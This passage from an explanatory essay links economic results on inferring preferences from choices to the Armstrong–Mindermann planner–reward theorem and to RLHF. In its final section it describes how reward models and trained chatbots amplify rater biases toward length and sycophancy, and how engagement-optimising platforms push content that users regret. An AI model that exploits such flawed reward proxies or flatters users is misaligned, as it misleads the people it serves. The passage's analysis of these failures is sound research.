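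People also make wrong forecasts. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point out that people often underestimate how much they will get used to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Kahneman and Sugden therefore consider replacing questions about what people would pay with the day reconstruction method, in which people go through the previous day episode by episode and report how they felt.

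If we measure people's happiness after they choose and find that someone picked the option that brings less happiness, we still don't know why. She may have misjudged how happy the options would make her, in which case better information could help, or she may have judged correctly but wanted something else more than happiness.

### Which group is happier?

So far we have taken people's ratings at face value. But most happiness surveys offer only a few ordered answers, and these may not reveal even which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose two groups answer as follows:

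| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 82% | 16% |
| Group B | 21% | 55% | 24% |

If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, group A averages 1.14 and group B averages 1.03, so A is happier. If we score them 0, 1 and 5, A averages 1.62 and B averages 1.75, so B is happier. People told us only the order of the answers, and both sets of scores preserve it.

Economists often use an ordered probit model instead of choosing scores. It assumes that each person has a hidden level of happiness h, that h follows a normal distribution in each group, and that people change their answer when h crosses certain cutoffs. With cutoffs at 0 and 1.5, these answers fit a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for group A, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 for group B, so A is again happier on average.

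But suppose that true happiness is e^h and not h. The cutoffs become 1 and about 4.5. Everyone gives the same answer as before, and anyone who was happier than someone else still is. If h has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of e^h is

e^(μ + σ²/2),

which is e^1.125 ≈ 3.1 for group A and e^1.3 ≈ 3.7 for group B. Now B is happier. The new scale stretches the top end, where B has more people.

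*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang 2019) shows that standard methods like this one can identify which group is happier on average only if the spread of happiness is exactly equal in both. Stretching the top of the scale far enough reverses the result if the less happy group has the larger spread, as here, and stretching the bottom far enough reverses it if the happier group has the larger spread.

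Dropping the assumption of a normal distribution doesn't help. Without some assumption about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer, we could be sure that A is happier only if nobody in A gave the lowest answer and nobody in B gave the highest. Otherwise a few members of A might be in despair, or a few members of B might be ecstatic, and we couldn't tell from their answers.

Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them with transformations they consider plausible. The areas included the effects of marriage, children and disability, as well as the Easterlin paradox, the finding that reported happiness hasn't risen over time as incomes have grown.

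Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2020 that a reversal may be possible but still implausible. In our example, B comes out ahead only if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is worth more than about 2.4 times the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy". Kaiser and Vendrik argue from other evidence that people use these scales roughly linearly. They also point out that relabeling the answers can't reverse every comparison. It can reverse this one because A has fewer people at both extremes. If A had more people than B at or above each answer, any increasing set of scores would put A ahead. In German survey data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they studied.

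Other researchers have proposed comparing medians, because stretching the scale never changes which group's median is higher. In our example, group A has the higher median whether we use h or e^h. But the median ignores how badly off people at the bottom are. If the unhappiest fifth of group B became much more miserable, its median would stay the same, though most of us would say the group was worse off.

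Researchers can also collect more data. In 2023, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed using the time people take to answer. People should answer faster the further their happiness is from a cutoff, so response times contain information about differences among people who give the same answer. Liu and Netzer could reject the usual assumptions in some cases, but their evidence was broadly consistent with the conclusions researchers had drawn from those assumptions. Their method also assumes that hesitation reflects closeness to a cutoff rather than, say, slow reading.

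Kaiser and Vendrik's reply seems to me to rescue many practical findings, because a result that fails only on a very odd scale still has some value. But it relies on an added assumption about how people use the scale, and comparisons that depend on small differences in spread will remain uncertain.

### Has life changed, or has the scale?

All of this assumes that people who feel the same give the same answer. Bond and Lang tested the hypothesis that different groups report happiness in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

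One remedy is to ask everyone to rate the same thing. Suppose Ann rates the darkness of a gray circle at 8 out of 10, while Ben rates the same circle at 6. If Ann then gives her life an 8 and Ben gives his a 6, they may be equally satisfied. In 2023 Benjamin, Heffetz and Kimball, with Kristen Cooper and Jiannan Zhou, used calibration questions based on this idea. They found substantial differences in how people use scales, related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for these differences changed some standard results. The correction depends on the assumption that people use the scale for their lives as they use it for the circle.

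There is also some evidence that people share a scale. In an earlier colonoscopy study, doctors' ratings of their patients' discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own ratings. Kahneman and colleagues compare pain with loudness and temperature, which are equally private but have long been measured by psychologists. They call measuring experienced utility "a difficult technical problem, not a hopeless quest".

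Changes within one person's life are harder to interpret. Suppose a woman gets a large raise. On a scale from 1 to 7, she reports a happiness of 4 before the raise, 6 just after it and 4 again three years later. She may have got used to the money and feel no better than before, or she may still feel much better but use 4 to mean "typical for me", and her new life has become typical. Bernheim shows that we can't distinguish the two from the reports alone. If everyone used the middle of the scale for a typical level of happiness, average reports would stay flat however much economic growth improved people's lives, so we couldn't infer from the Easterlin paradox whether growth had improved them.

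Choices can sometimes help us interpret reported well-being. People with a colostomy, a surgical opening for bodily waste, report being about as happy as everyone else, but many would pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim thinks they have probably changed how they use the happiness scale. Or they may feel as good as other people and want the reversal for reasons other than happiness.

Brain scans don't avoid the problem, because researchers can learn that activity in some region indicates pleasure only by comparing it with what people report or choose. If reports and brain activity are correlated, they have something in common, but Bernheim objects that this doesn't show that either measures well-being.

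### What should count?

Even if we could measure perfectly, we would still have to decide what we ought to measure. Bernheim imagines a pill that produces all the sensations of a two-week vacation and convinces people who take it that the vacation really happened. If only feelings matter, the pill is as good as the trip. He suspects that many people would still choose the trip, and sees no valid reason to overrule them.

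Kahneman and colleagues' method applies where a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility a relevant standard. They don't claim that feelings are all that matters. The value judgment is easy to accept for cold water and colonoscopies, where the pain is most of what a person cares about, but much harder to accept for raising children or looking after a dying parent.

Broader questions, about satisfaction with life as a whole, cover more of what people care about. But Bernheim argues that we also need to know how much weight each thing gets in the answer. He imagines a woman named Norma at a party. She says she would be happier with wine but chooses soda because she has to drive home. Her answer about happiness leaves out part of what matters to her. If we ask about satisfaction instead, she may think mainly of times when she finished something difficult, because her parents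 used the word on those occasions. When she chooses a drink, she weighs the considerations for the same purpose as a planner who has to pick one for her.

One response is to ask about many aspects of well-being separately and then estimate how much weight people give each. In 2014 Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot did this by asking people to choose between hypothetical options that differed in these aspects. Their approach covers much more than pleasure, but the weights come from choices, so we can't use them to judge whether people give an aspect too much weight.

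Adding up feelings over time raises a similar question. Bernheim points out that if we ask someone how she feels at random moments, we learn nothing about how to weigh those moments against one another. Kahneman and colleagues weigh them equally, which has the advantage of treating her later years as no less important than her present ones. But their method also counts a life that starts badly and gets better as equally good as one with the same moments in reverse order, and a person might reasonably prefer the first.

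People may also report more happiness than they feel. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 out of 7, although such ratings were common when they described the past. In another comparison, one group said how happy they would be after some misfortune, and a second group, asked how happy they would *report* being, gave higher numbers. Bernheim accepts that choices also have flaws, but economists can often check what people say they would buy against what they do buy, while no one can check reported happiness against actual happiness.

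Bernheim would still collect these reports and use them to predict what people would choose if they understood their options. Suppose people move to distant suburbs because they underestimate how much they will dislike the commute. We could compare the reported happiness of people with long and short commutes to estimate which home an informed buyer would pick. We would no longer have to decide whether happiness or life satisfaction is the right measure, because both can help predict that choice.

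However, we most need such predictions where we don't trust people's choices, and there we can't test them. The estimate for the commuters assumes that an informed buyer would choose the home that makes her happier. In the survey by Benjamin and his co-authors, respondents said about one time in six that they would choose the option they expected to make them less happy, and a buyer who wants the bigger house for her children may do the same.

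## How do the economic results compare with the planner–reward theorem?

Every method so far relies on an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. Afriat, for example, assumed that they maximize utility, and in models of limited attention they overlook options in a particular way. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we could infer about a person's goals if we knew everything she would ever do but made no such assumption.

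In the theorem's setting, a person moves through a series of situations, called states. In each state she takes one of several actions, which affects which state comes next. Her policy, π, lists the action she takes in every state. A reward function, R, represents her goals by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, so it represents all her rationality and bias. A perfect planner returns the policy with the highest total reward, while a biased planner may return a worse one.

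A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and how each action affects the next state, and wants to find p and R.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. Given a person's policy π, let p be the planner that always returns π, so that p(R) = π for every reward function R. They also prove that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. So a person's complete behavior rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could never produce that behavior.

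### Three accounts of one lunch

Our woman at lunch has a policy with two states. A week ahead she orders fruit, and on the day she takes cake. Here are three pairs that fit:

| Planner | Fruit, week ahead | Cake, week ahead | Fruit, on the day | Cake, on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns her actual policy whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
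| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

On the first account, she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. On the second, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. On the third, she always does what she least wants to do. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate, and we can construct all three for any policy. The second pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The third reverses the sign of those rewards and uses a planner that minimizes reward instead of maximizing it.

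Suppose again that a colleague has to place next week's order for her. He should order fruit if the second account is right and cake if the third is right. If the first is right, it doesn't matter which he orders. Watching more lunches won't help him decide, because all three accounts predict the same behavior at every lunch.

The zero rewards correspond to the constant utility function, and the second pair is close to Reny's trivial function. That pair also resembles the interpretation in which the woman makes no mistake, so a degenerate account isn't always absurd.

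Someone who knows nothing about a person's goals can't act safely on her behalf either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. Whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

If the colleague places a single order, and each dessert could be worth anything from −1 to 1, his largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when he orders a dessert worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin reduces his worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other way of choosing does better. A sensible guess may still do much better on average.

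### Why simplicity doesn't help

Most people would dismiss the clockwork account as contrived. Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that this principle doesn't pick out a person's true goals. They measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

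Suppose the shortest program for any planner–reward pair compatible with the woman's policy is 1,000 bits long. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives her policy, so one more short instruction turns the program into one for the policy. Another short instruction builds the second degenerate pair by giving a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. If these instructions take 30 bits in total, this degenerate pair takes at most 1,030 bits. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs, so the true pair can't be much simpler than any of the three. Reversing the signs in the true pair also takes only a few bits, so a pair with exactly the opposite goals is about as simple.

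Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results by assuming that the programming language can express the extra instructions briefly. Without this assumption the results can fail, for example in a language where the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair. Nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a realistic account of a person has to specify the size of each bias and explain, for example, why anchoring seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. Much of that information may already be in that person's policy, so they add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that one person may change her mind about it. A realistic account would therefore have to settle questions that her behavior leaves open. Finally, nobody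 has found a simple way to infer goals from behavior, despite a long search.

The conjecture could be false. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behavior might store her goals and plan how to reach them, just as a short program that predicts the positions of the planets would probably contain the law of gravity. We might then be able to read her goals from the program with little extra code. But the degenerate pairs would still be at most a few bits longer than the pair that contains her goals.

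A few bits can matter because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability. A pair that is 10 bits simpler than another is about 1,000 times as likely. But a difference that small may depend on the programming language, and we have no reason to expect it to favor the true pair.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If we look only for a simple reward function, we get one that is zero everywhere, and if we look only for a simple planner, we get the one that takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but we could still meet that requirement by using the first pair in some states and the second in others. Counting running time doesn't exclude the first pair, which runs about as fast as the policy.

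### Bus engines and discounting

Economists have found a milder version of this problem in decisions that affect later ones. In 1987 John Rust studied one such decision, when to replace a bus engine. In a dynamic discrete choice model like his, a person in state s gets a payoff r(s, a) from action a, plus a random shock that she can see but the observer can't. She discounts the future by a factor β per period. She picks the action with the highest sum of the shock and

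Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of the next state).

If the shocks have an extreme value distribution, her choices follow the logit rule, with Q in place of utility. We can work out the differences in Q between actions from how often she takes each one, but we can't tell how much of a difference comes from payoffs now and how much from what she expects later.

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that choices alone don't identify a person's payoffs, beliefs and discount factor together. Economists usually assume that the person's beliefs about the next state are correct, but to identify the payoffs they must also fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and a reference payoff in each state.

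The payoffs we infer from someone's choices depend on her discount factor, the weight she gives to the future. Suppose she takes fruit and cake equally often, and fruit makes her feel better tomorrow by an amount worth 4. If she gives tomorrow half weight, cake must be worth 2 more than fruit today. If she ignores tomorrow, the two must be worth the same today. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) credits Rust with showing in 1994 that the discount factor is not identified without further restrictions. It credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with showing in 2002 that choice probabilities can't separate the discount factor from current payoffs if preferences are unrestricted.

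Even for a single choice, the values economists infer depend on the distribution they assume for the shocks. Suppose someone takes fruit over cake three days in four. With extreme value shocks of the usual size, fruit must be worth about 1.1 more to her than cake. But if the shock favors fruit by 1 on three days in four and cake by 3 on the fourth, it averages zero, and she would make the same choices even if cake were worth 0.5 more than fruit. According to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), economists can't identify the discount factor if they leave the distribution of the shocks almost unrestricted.

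A version of the engine problem shows why we also need reference payoffs. Each year, the manager of a bus with a worn engine can keep the engine or replace it. If he replaces it, he has a new engine next year, which is worn the year after. Let β be 0.9 and let the shocks be extreme value shocks of the usual size. Here are two accounts of his yearly costs:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
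| Keeping a worn engine | 6 | 5 |
| Replacing a worn engine | 10 | 0 |
| Running a new engine | 0 | 9 |

On both accounts he replaces a worn engine about 63% of the time, because the second account makes a bus with a worn engine worth 10 more to him whether he keeps the engine or replaces it. If he keeps it, he saves 1 now compared with the first account, and next year the bus is again worth 10 more, which counts as 9 today. If he replaces it, he saves 10 now. Running the new engine next year costs him 9 more, but the engine is worn the year after, and the extra 10 that the bus is then worth, discounted to 9, offsets that cost.

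In general, we can take any function Φ of the state and replace the payoffs with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (the expected value of Φ in the next state)

without changing anyone's behavior. In the example, Φ is 10 for a worn engine and 0 for a new one. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving that this is essentially the only ambiguity left once we know the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and how the states change.

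The ambiguity matters when we predict what the manager would do in new circumstances. Suppose manufacturers start selling engines that never wear out. On the first account, the manager will replace a worn engine almost at once, because the new one costs nothing to run. On the second, he will almost never replace it, because the new one would cost him 9 every year.

If we know what a new engine costs to buy and run, we can work out the cost of keeping a worn one. But Rawat and Rust warn that if we fix the reference payoffs wrongly, the model will still fit perfectly, but its other payoffs and its predictions about new circumstances may be wrong. At the extreme, we could set the payoff of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This fits any behavior in which every action has a nonzero probability, much like the degenerate pair that rewards whatever a person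 does.

Sometimes there is a natural reference payoff. In a 2026 study described by Rawat and Rust, Lee and co-authors examined people who read fiction in installments. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the series, so the researchers set the payoff of stopping to zero.

### The same model in machine learning

Machine learning researchers arrived at almost the same model by a different route. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the person has no hidden shocks but gets a bonus for being unpredictable. In each state she sets the probability π(a) of each action to maximize

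Σ π(a)·Q(a) − Σ π(a)·log π(a).

The second part, including the minus sign, is the entropy of her choice. It is zero if she always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. At the maximum, log π(a) equals Q(a) plus the same constant for every action, which gives the logit rule again. Kang proves that the two models imply the same behavior if the shocks average zero and their size matches the bonus, so no one could tell the models apart from a record of what a person did. An algorithm based on the entropy model leaves the same ambiguity about the manager's costs.

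The models still explain differently why people vary their choices. Suppose the manager keeps a worn engine one year and replaces a similar one the next. In the economic model, he has a good reason each time, but we can't see it. In the entropy model, he benefits from varying his choices. Rawat and Rust add that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method based on a similar formula, treats the variation as error. So researchers who agree on the formula can disagree about whether a person ever makes a mistake.

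### The results side by side

Dynamic discrete choice models leave payoffs ambiguous even though they specify the planner in detail. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a behavioral model as a function from reward functions to policies, which is a fixed planner. Given this planner, we can ask how far behavior narrows down the rewards. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, Armstrong and Mindermann instead consider an observer who must learn both the behavioral model and the rewards from the same data. The table compares their result with the economic ones.

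| Result | Assumptions | Left free | What data could refute the assumptions | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat's theorem | She maximizes, and more is better | Her utility function | A violation of GARP | A set of possible rankings |
| Models of bounded rationality | She follows one of a family of procedures | Her ranking, and details such as what she notices | Choices that violate the model's axioms | Part of her ranking, which depends on the family |
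| Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu | Everyone maximizes, and we see only totals | Everyone's tastes and endowments | Only totals that violate Walras's law, homogeneity or continuity | Nobody's preferences |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Which choices count, and which conditions are irrelevant to welfare | Why her choices conflict | None, because P\* is a rule for judging welfare | P\*, which may leave many options unranked |
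| Dynamic discrete choice | Her beliefs, the discount factor, the shocks and reference payoffs | All other payoffs | None, unless we also restrict the payoffs | All other payoffs |
| Planner–reward theorem | We know her whole policy | Her planner and her rewards | None | Only the policy, which we already knew |

Allowing a family of planners instead of just one can be enough to reverse our conclusions about what someone prefers. The four choices in the earlier example implied that the person prefers c to a if she was shortlisting, but a to c if she was misreading menus. The planner–reward theorem allows every possible planner, so this kind of reversal is possible for every pair of options.

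The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem leaves preferences undetermined for a different reason. Each person's planner is taken as known, but we don't know who bought what. The planner–reward theorem applies even when we know all of the person's behavior.

Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids the theorem because P\* comes directly from the choices, not from a hidden reward function. But they still have to decide on a welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices that count as evidence. This decision plays a role similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could deduce from observation alone.

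### Where the comparison breaks down

The economic results give more reason for hope than the planner–reward theorem, partly because new data can still help. The consistent shopper's two purchases didn't show whether she prefers 3 kilos each of rice and beans to Friday's bundle, but we could find out by offering her a choice between the two. In the engine example, we could tell the two accounts apart by watching what the manager does when he can buy an engine that never wears out. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and co-authors that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments identifies her rewards up to a constant.

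These methods work because we have fixed the planner. We take it as given that the manager looks ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, so we must explain a surprising choice by his costs. If we allow any planner, we can explain the same choice by a quirk in how he plans. Armstrong and Mindermann say that observing someone in more environments won't necessarily remove this ambiguity.

We also don't always need to identify everything. Rawat and Rust point out that some predictions are the same for all the payoffs that fit. If the government paid the manager 2 each time he replaced an engine, both accounts imply that he would replace a worn one about 85% of the time instead of 63%. The predictions match because the subsidy changes his costs by a known amount and doesn't change how engines wear. So we could choose the subsidy well without knowing which account is true.

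Economists also restrict the preferences they attribute to people, usually by assuming that more is better. This assumption doesn't answer the theorem on its own, because if we allow every planner, any reward function that rises with every good still fits any behavior. Afriat's test can detect inconsistency only because it restricts the planner as well. The assumption is also much easier to defend for money than for a choice between fruit and cake, where neither option is simply more of the same thing.

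If we know enough about someone's goals, we can learn about her planner instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the servers' beliefs, they could work out how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. Kőszegi and Rabin similarly inferred their gambler's false belief from an assumption about how she values money. Both inferences still depend on the assumption that people choose sensibly given what they believe.

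Evidence about how someone thinks can also provide information that their policy does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player named Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob. She may want the money and call because Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. Alice makes the same call in both cases, even though her goals are opposites.

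If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might see whether she calls when she thinks she will win or when she thinks she will lose. But we would have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. Eye-tracking studies have a similar problem of interpretation.

Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because if we count speaking as an action, her policy already includes everything she would say. Suppose the woman at lunch eats the cake and then says she wishes she had taken the fruit. We would normally take this as evidence that the cake was a mistake. But the second degenerate pair fits it too, by giving her a reward of 1 for eating the cake and another 1 for saying she regrets it. To prefer the ordinary reading, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say.

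## What follows for AI systems that learn preferences from people?

Companies that build chatbots have to make assumptions of this kind too, because they train their systems partly on people's choices. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading AI laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). People called raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

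The standard reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit rule for two options, with scores in place of utilities and the precision λ set to 1. Developers fit the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. With a single pair, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, so if raters prefer answer A to answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, A's score is higher by ln(73/27), or about 1. In practice, a neural network computes the scores from the text, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

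### A bias toward length

Suppose a short answer A is better than a long answer B by 0.5, but length impresses the raters, who overrate B by 1. They choose as if B were better by 0.5, so B wins 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 62% of the time, and the reward model ranks B higher. More data would make us more confident in this wrong ranking. A 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 after 100 comparisons and from 0.46 to 0.54 after 10,000.

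Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that if the reward model has the right form and the best answer has a clear lead, the expected loss from choosing the top-scoring answer falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. In our example, convergence is just as fast but harmful. With 100 raters, the chance that a majority would favor A is already below 1%.

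Training then exaggerates the error. Developers typically maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/c), where c is the weight on the penalty. If the original chatbot gave A and B equally often, B scores 0.5 higher, and c is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives B about e^5, or 148, times as often as A. Users will then see A less than 1% of the time, although raters picked it 38% of the time.

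If raters really did find long answers more useful, so that B was worth 0.5 more to them, they would produce the same data, and the reward model would be right.

The Bradley–Terry model is testable because it requires log odds to add up. If the log odds of choosing A over B are 0.5, and those of choosing B over C are also 0.5, then the log odds of choosing A over C must be 1, which means A wins 73% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case that fails this test. Raters prefer one answer to a second 98% of the time, the second to a third 94% of the time, and the third to the first 64% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle. With a fourth answer added, the raters' choices favor one pair of answers on average, while the best-fitting scores favor the other pair. But a length bias that adds a fixed amount to each answer's score passes the test, because the biased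 scores obey the same formula as unbiased ones.

We could measure the effect of length by asking raters to compare an answer with a padded copy of itself. If the padded copy wins 73% of the time, padding adds about 1 to the log-odds that an answer is preferred. We would still have to decide whether the raters are making a mistake or have a taste for longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people with reward models on similarly altered answers and finds that the models often rely on such features more heavily than people do. The finished system can therefore be more biased than its raters.

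### Wrong models of the chooser

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied for some years what happens when the assumed link between goals and behavior is wrong. In 2019 Rohin Shah and co-authors tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. The planner–reward theorem rules out doing this from behavior alone, so they added information. In one version, the system first watched simulated people perform tasks whose rewards it knew. In another, it started by assuming that people are nearly optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that they concluded the approach faces significant practical challenges.

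*Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A system that wrongly assumes she follows the logit rule infers that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one. In these simulations, using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Some irrationality even helped a system that had the right model. This is plausible because a person who errs more often when two options are close in value reveals how strong her preferences are, while a perfect chooser reveals only their order.

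Theorists then asked how wrong a model of human behavior can be before the inferred rewards become useless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a system tolerates many kinds of misspecification if it assumes the logit rule, but none if it assumes perfect optimization. No standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small, specially constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under reasonable assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild misspecification can lead to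 very large errors.

In a Bradley–Terry model, a small error in how often a rater picks an option can be harmless or serious, depending on how close the rate is to 0% or 100%. If a rater picks A over B 51% of the time when an unbiased rater would pick it 50% of the time, A's inferred lead in score is off by 0.04. If she picks it 99% of the time instead of 99.9%, the lead is 4.6 instead of 6.9. Both errors are about one percentage point, but the second changes the score lead more than fifty times as much.

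Recent work studies people whose behavior changes as they learn. Someone who soon finds the best route to work and sticks to it gives little evidence of how she ranks the bad routes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that a system can't generally recover such a person's full preferences if it assumes only that she learns to act well. It can do better if she follows the logit rule throughout, but that requires her to know the value of every option perfectly, which real people don't.

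*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether we can identify a user's bias from her behavior at all. A user may keep returning to a service because it is better, or because confirmation bias makes her learn more from good experiences than from bad ones. The paper's method diagnoses bias by intervening rather than watching users, using techniques adapted from those attackers use to tamper with rewards.

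### Engagement that users regret

Video and social media sites learn mainly from clicks and viewing time. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that aims solely to make its users happy but observes only their engagement. Its users have long-run preferences, but they often decide on impulse whether to keep watching.

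Suppose a user gains 3 from seeing her friends' news, which comes first in her feed, and loses 0.25 on every further item she watches on impulse. A session is worth 2.75 to her if she watches 2 items, 0.75 if she watches 10, and −1.75 if she watches 20. If the platform makes the feed compelling enough to keep her watching for 20 items, she may delete the app. Until she does, the changes that make her worse off also increase her viewing time, so they look like improvements in the data. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that higher engagement can also come from content that users value more, so the platform can't tell from viewing time alone which kind of change it has made.

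Field studies have compared what users engage with to what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues had about 800 Twitter users judge both the tweets that the site's algorithm picked for them and a chronological feed of the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not its political ones.

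In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their future phone use, and many did. Their model implies that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate rests on taking a person's plan as a better guide to what they want than their later behavior, as some economists do for the woman who orders fruit and then takes cake.

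Replacing engagement with stated preference has drawbacks too. Milli and her colleagues found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility but might reinforce echo chambers. People may also ask for documentaries because they like to think of themselves as people who watch them.

### One reward model for people who disagree

Even raters who make no mistakes may want different things. RLHF fits a single set of scores to all of them, so it describes what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call a "mythical user". They measure how badly a method can serve the real users by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

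In their model, each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, who chooses by the logit rule with precision β. Suppose β is 5. One user in five values a special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority pick the special answer over any other 99% of the time, and the majority pick it 38% of the time, so overall it wins

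0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 50%

of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so all the data look like coin tosses. But the special answer gives users an average utility of 0.2, while any other gives them 0.08.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell which answer is special. With many answers to guess from, it will almost always pick one that is 2.5 times worse. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from 50%, because the logit curve flattens out. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

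(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat on average in the raters' comparisons, instead of scoring each answer. RLHF can do much worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers limit how far the chatbot may move from its original behavior. In Gölz and colleagues' proof of this, most comparisons in the example involve an answer that the chatbot can almost never give. The scores fit those comparisons and are therefore less accurate for the two answers the chatbot has to choose between.

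*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the original chatbot gives. If the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. So developers can avoid the worst results by having raters compare the chatbot's own typical answers, though pooling will still cause some loss.

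We can reduce that loss if we know something about each user. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe a method that gives different answers to different groups, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.12 with coffees served at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning. Learning one policy for everybody raised average welfare but left some groups worse off than random service would have.

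Better data about individuals don't determine how to weigh people against each other. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of social choice. If people vote separately on each decision and only the direction of a vote counts, nobody gains by exaggerating. But in the example with the special answer, the majority would vote against that answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive methods that maximize average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, though somebody still has to set the limit.

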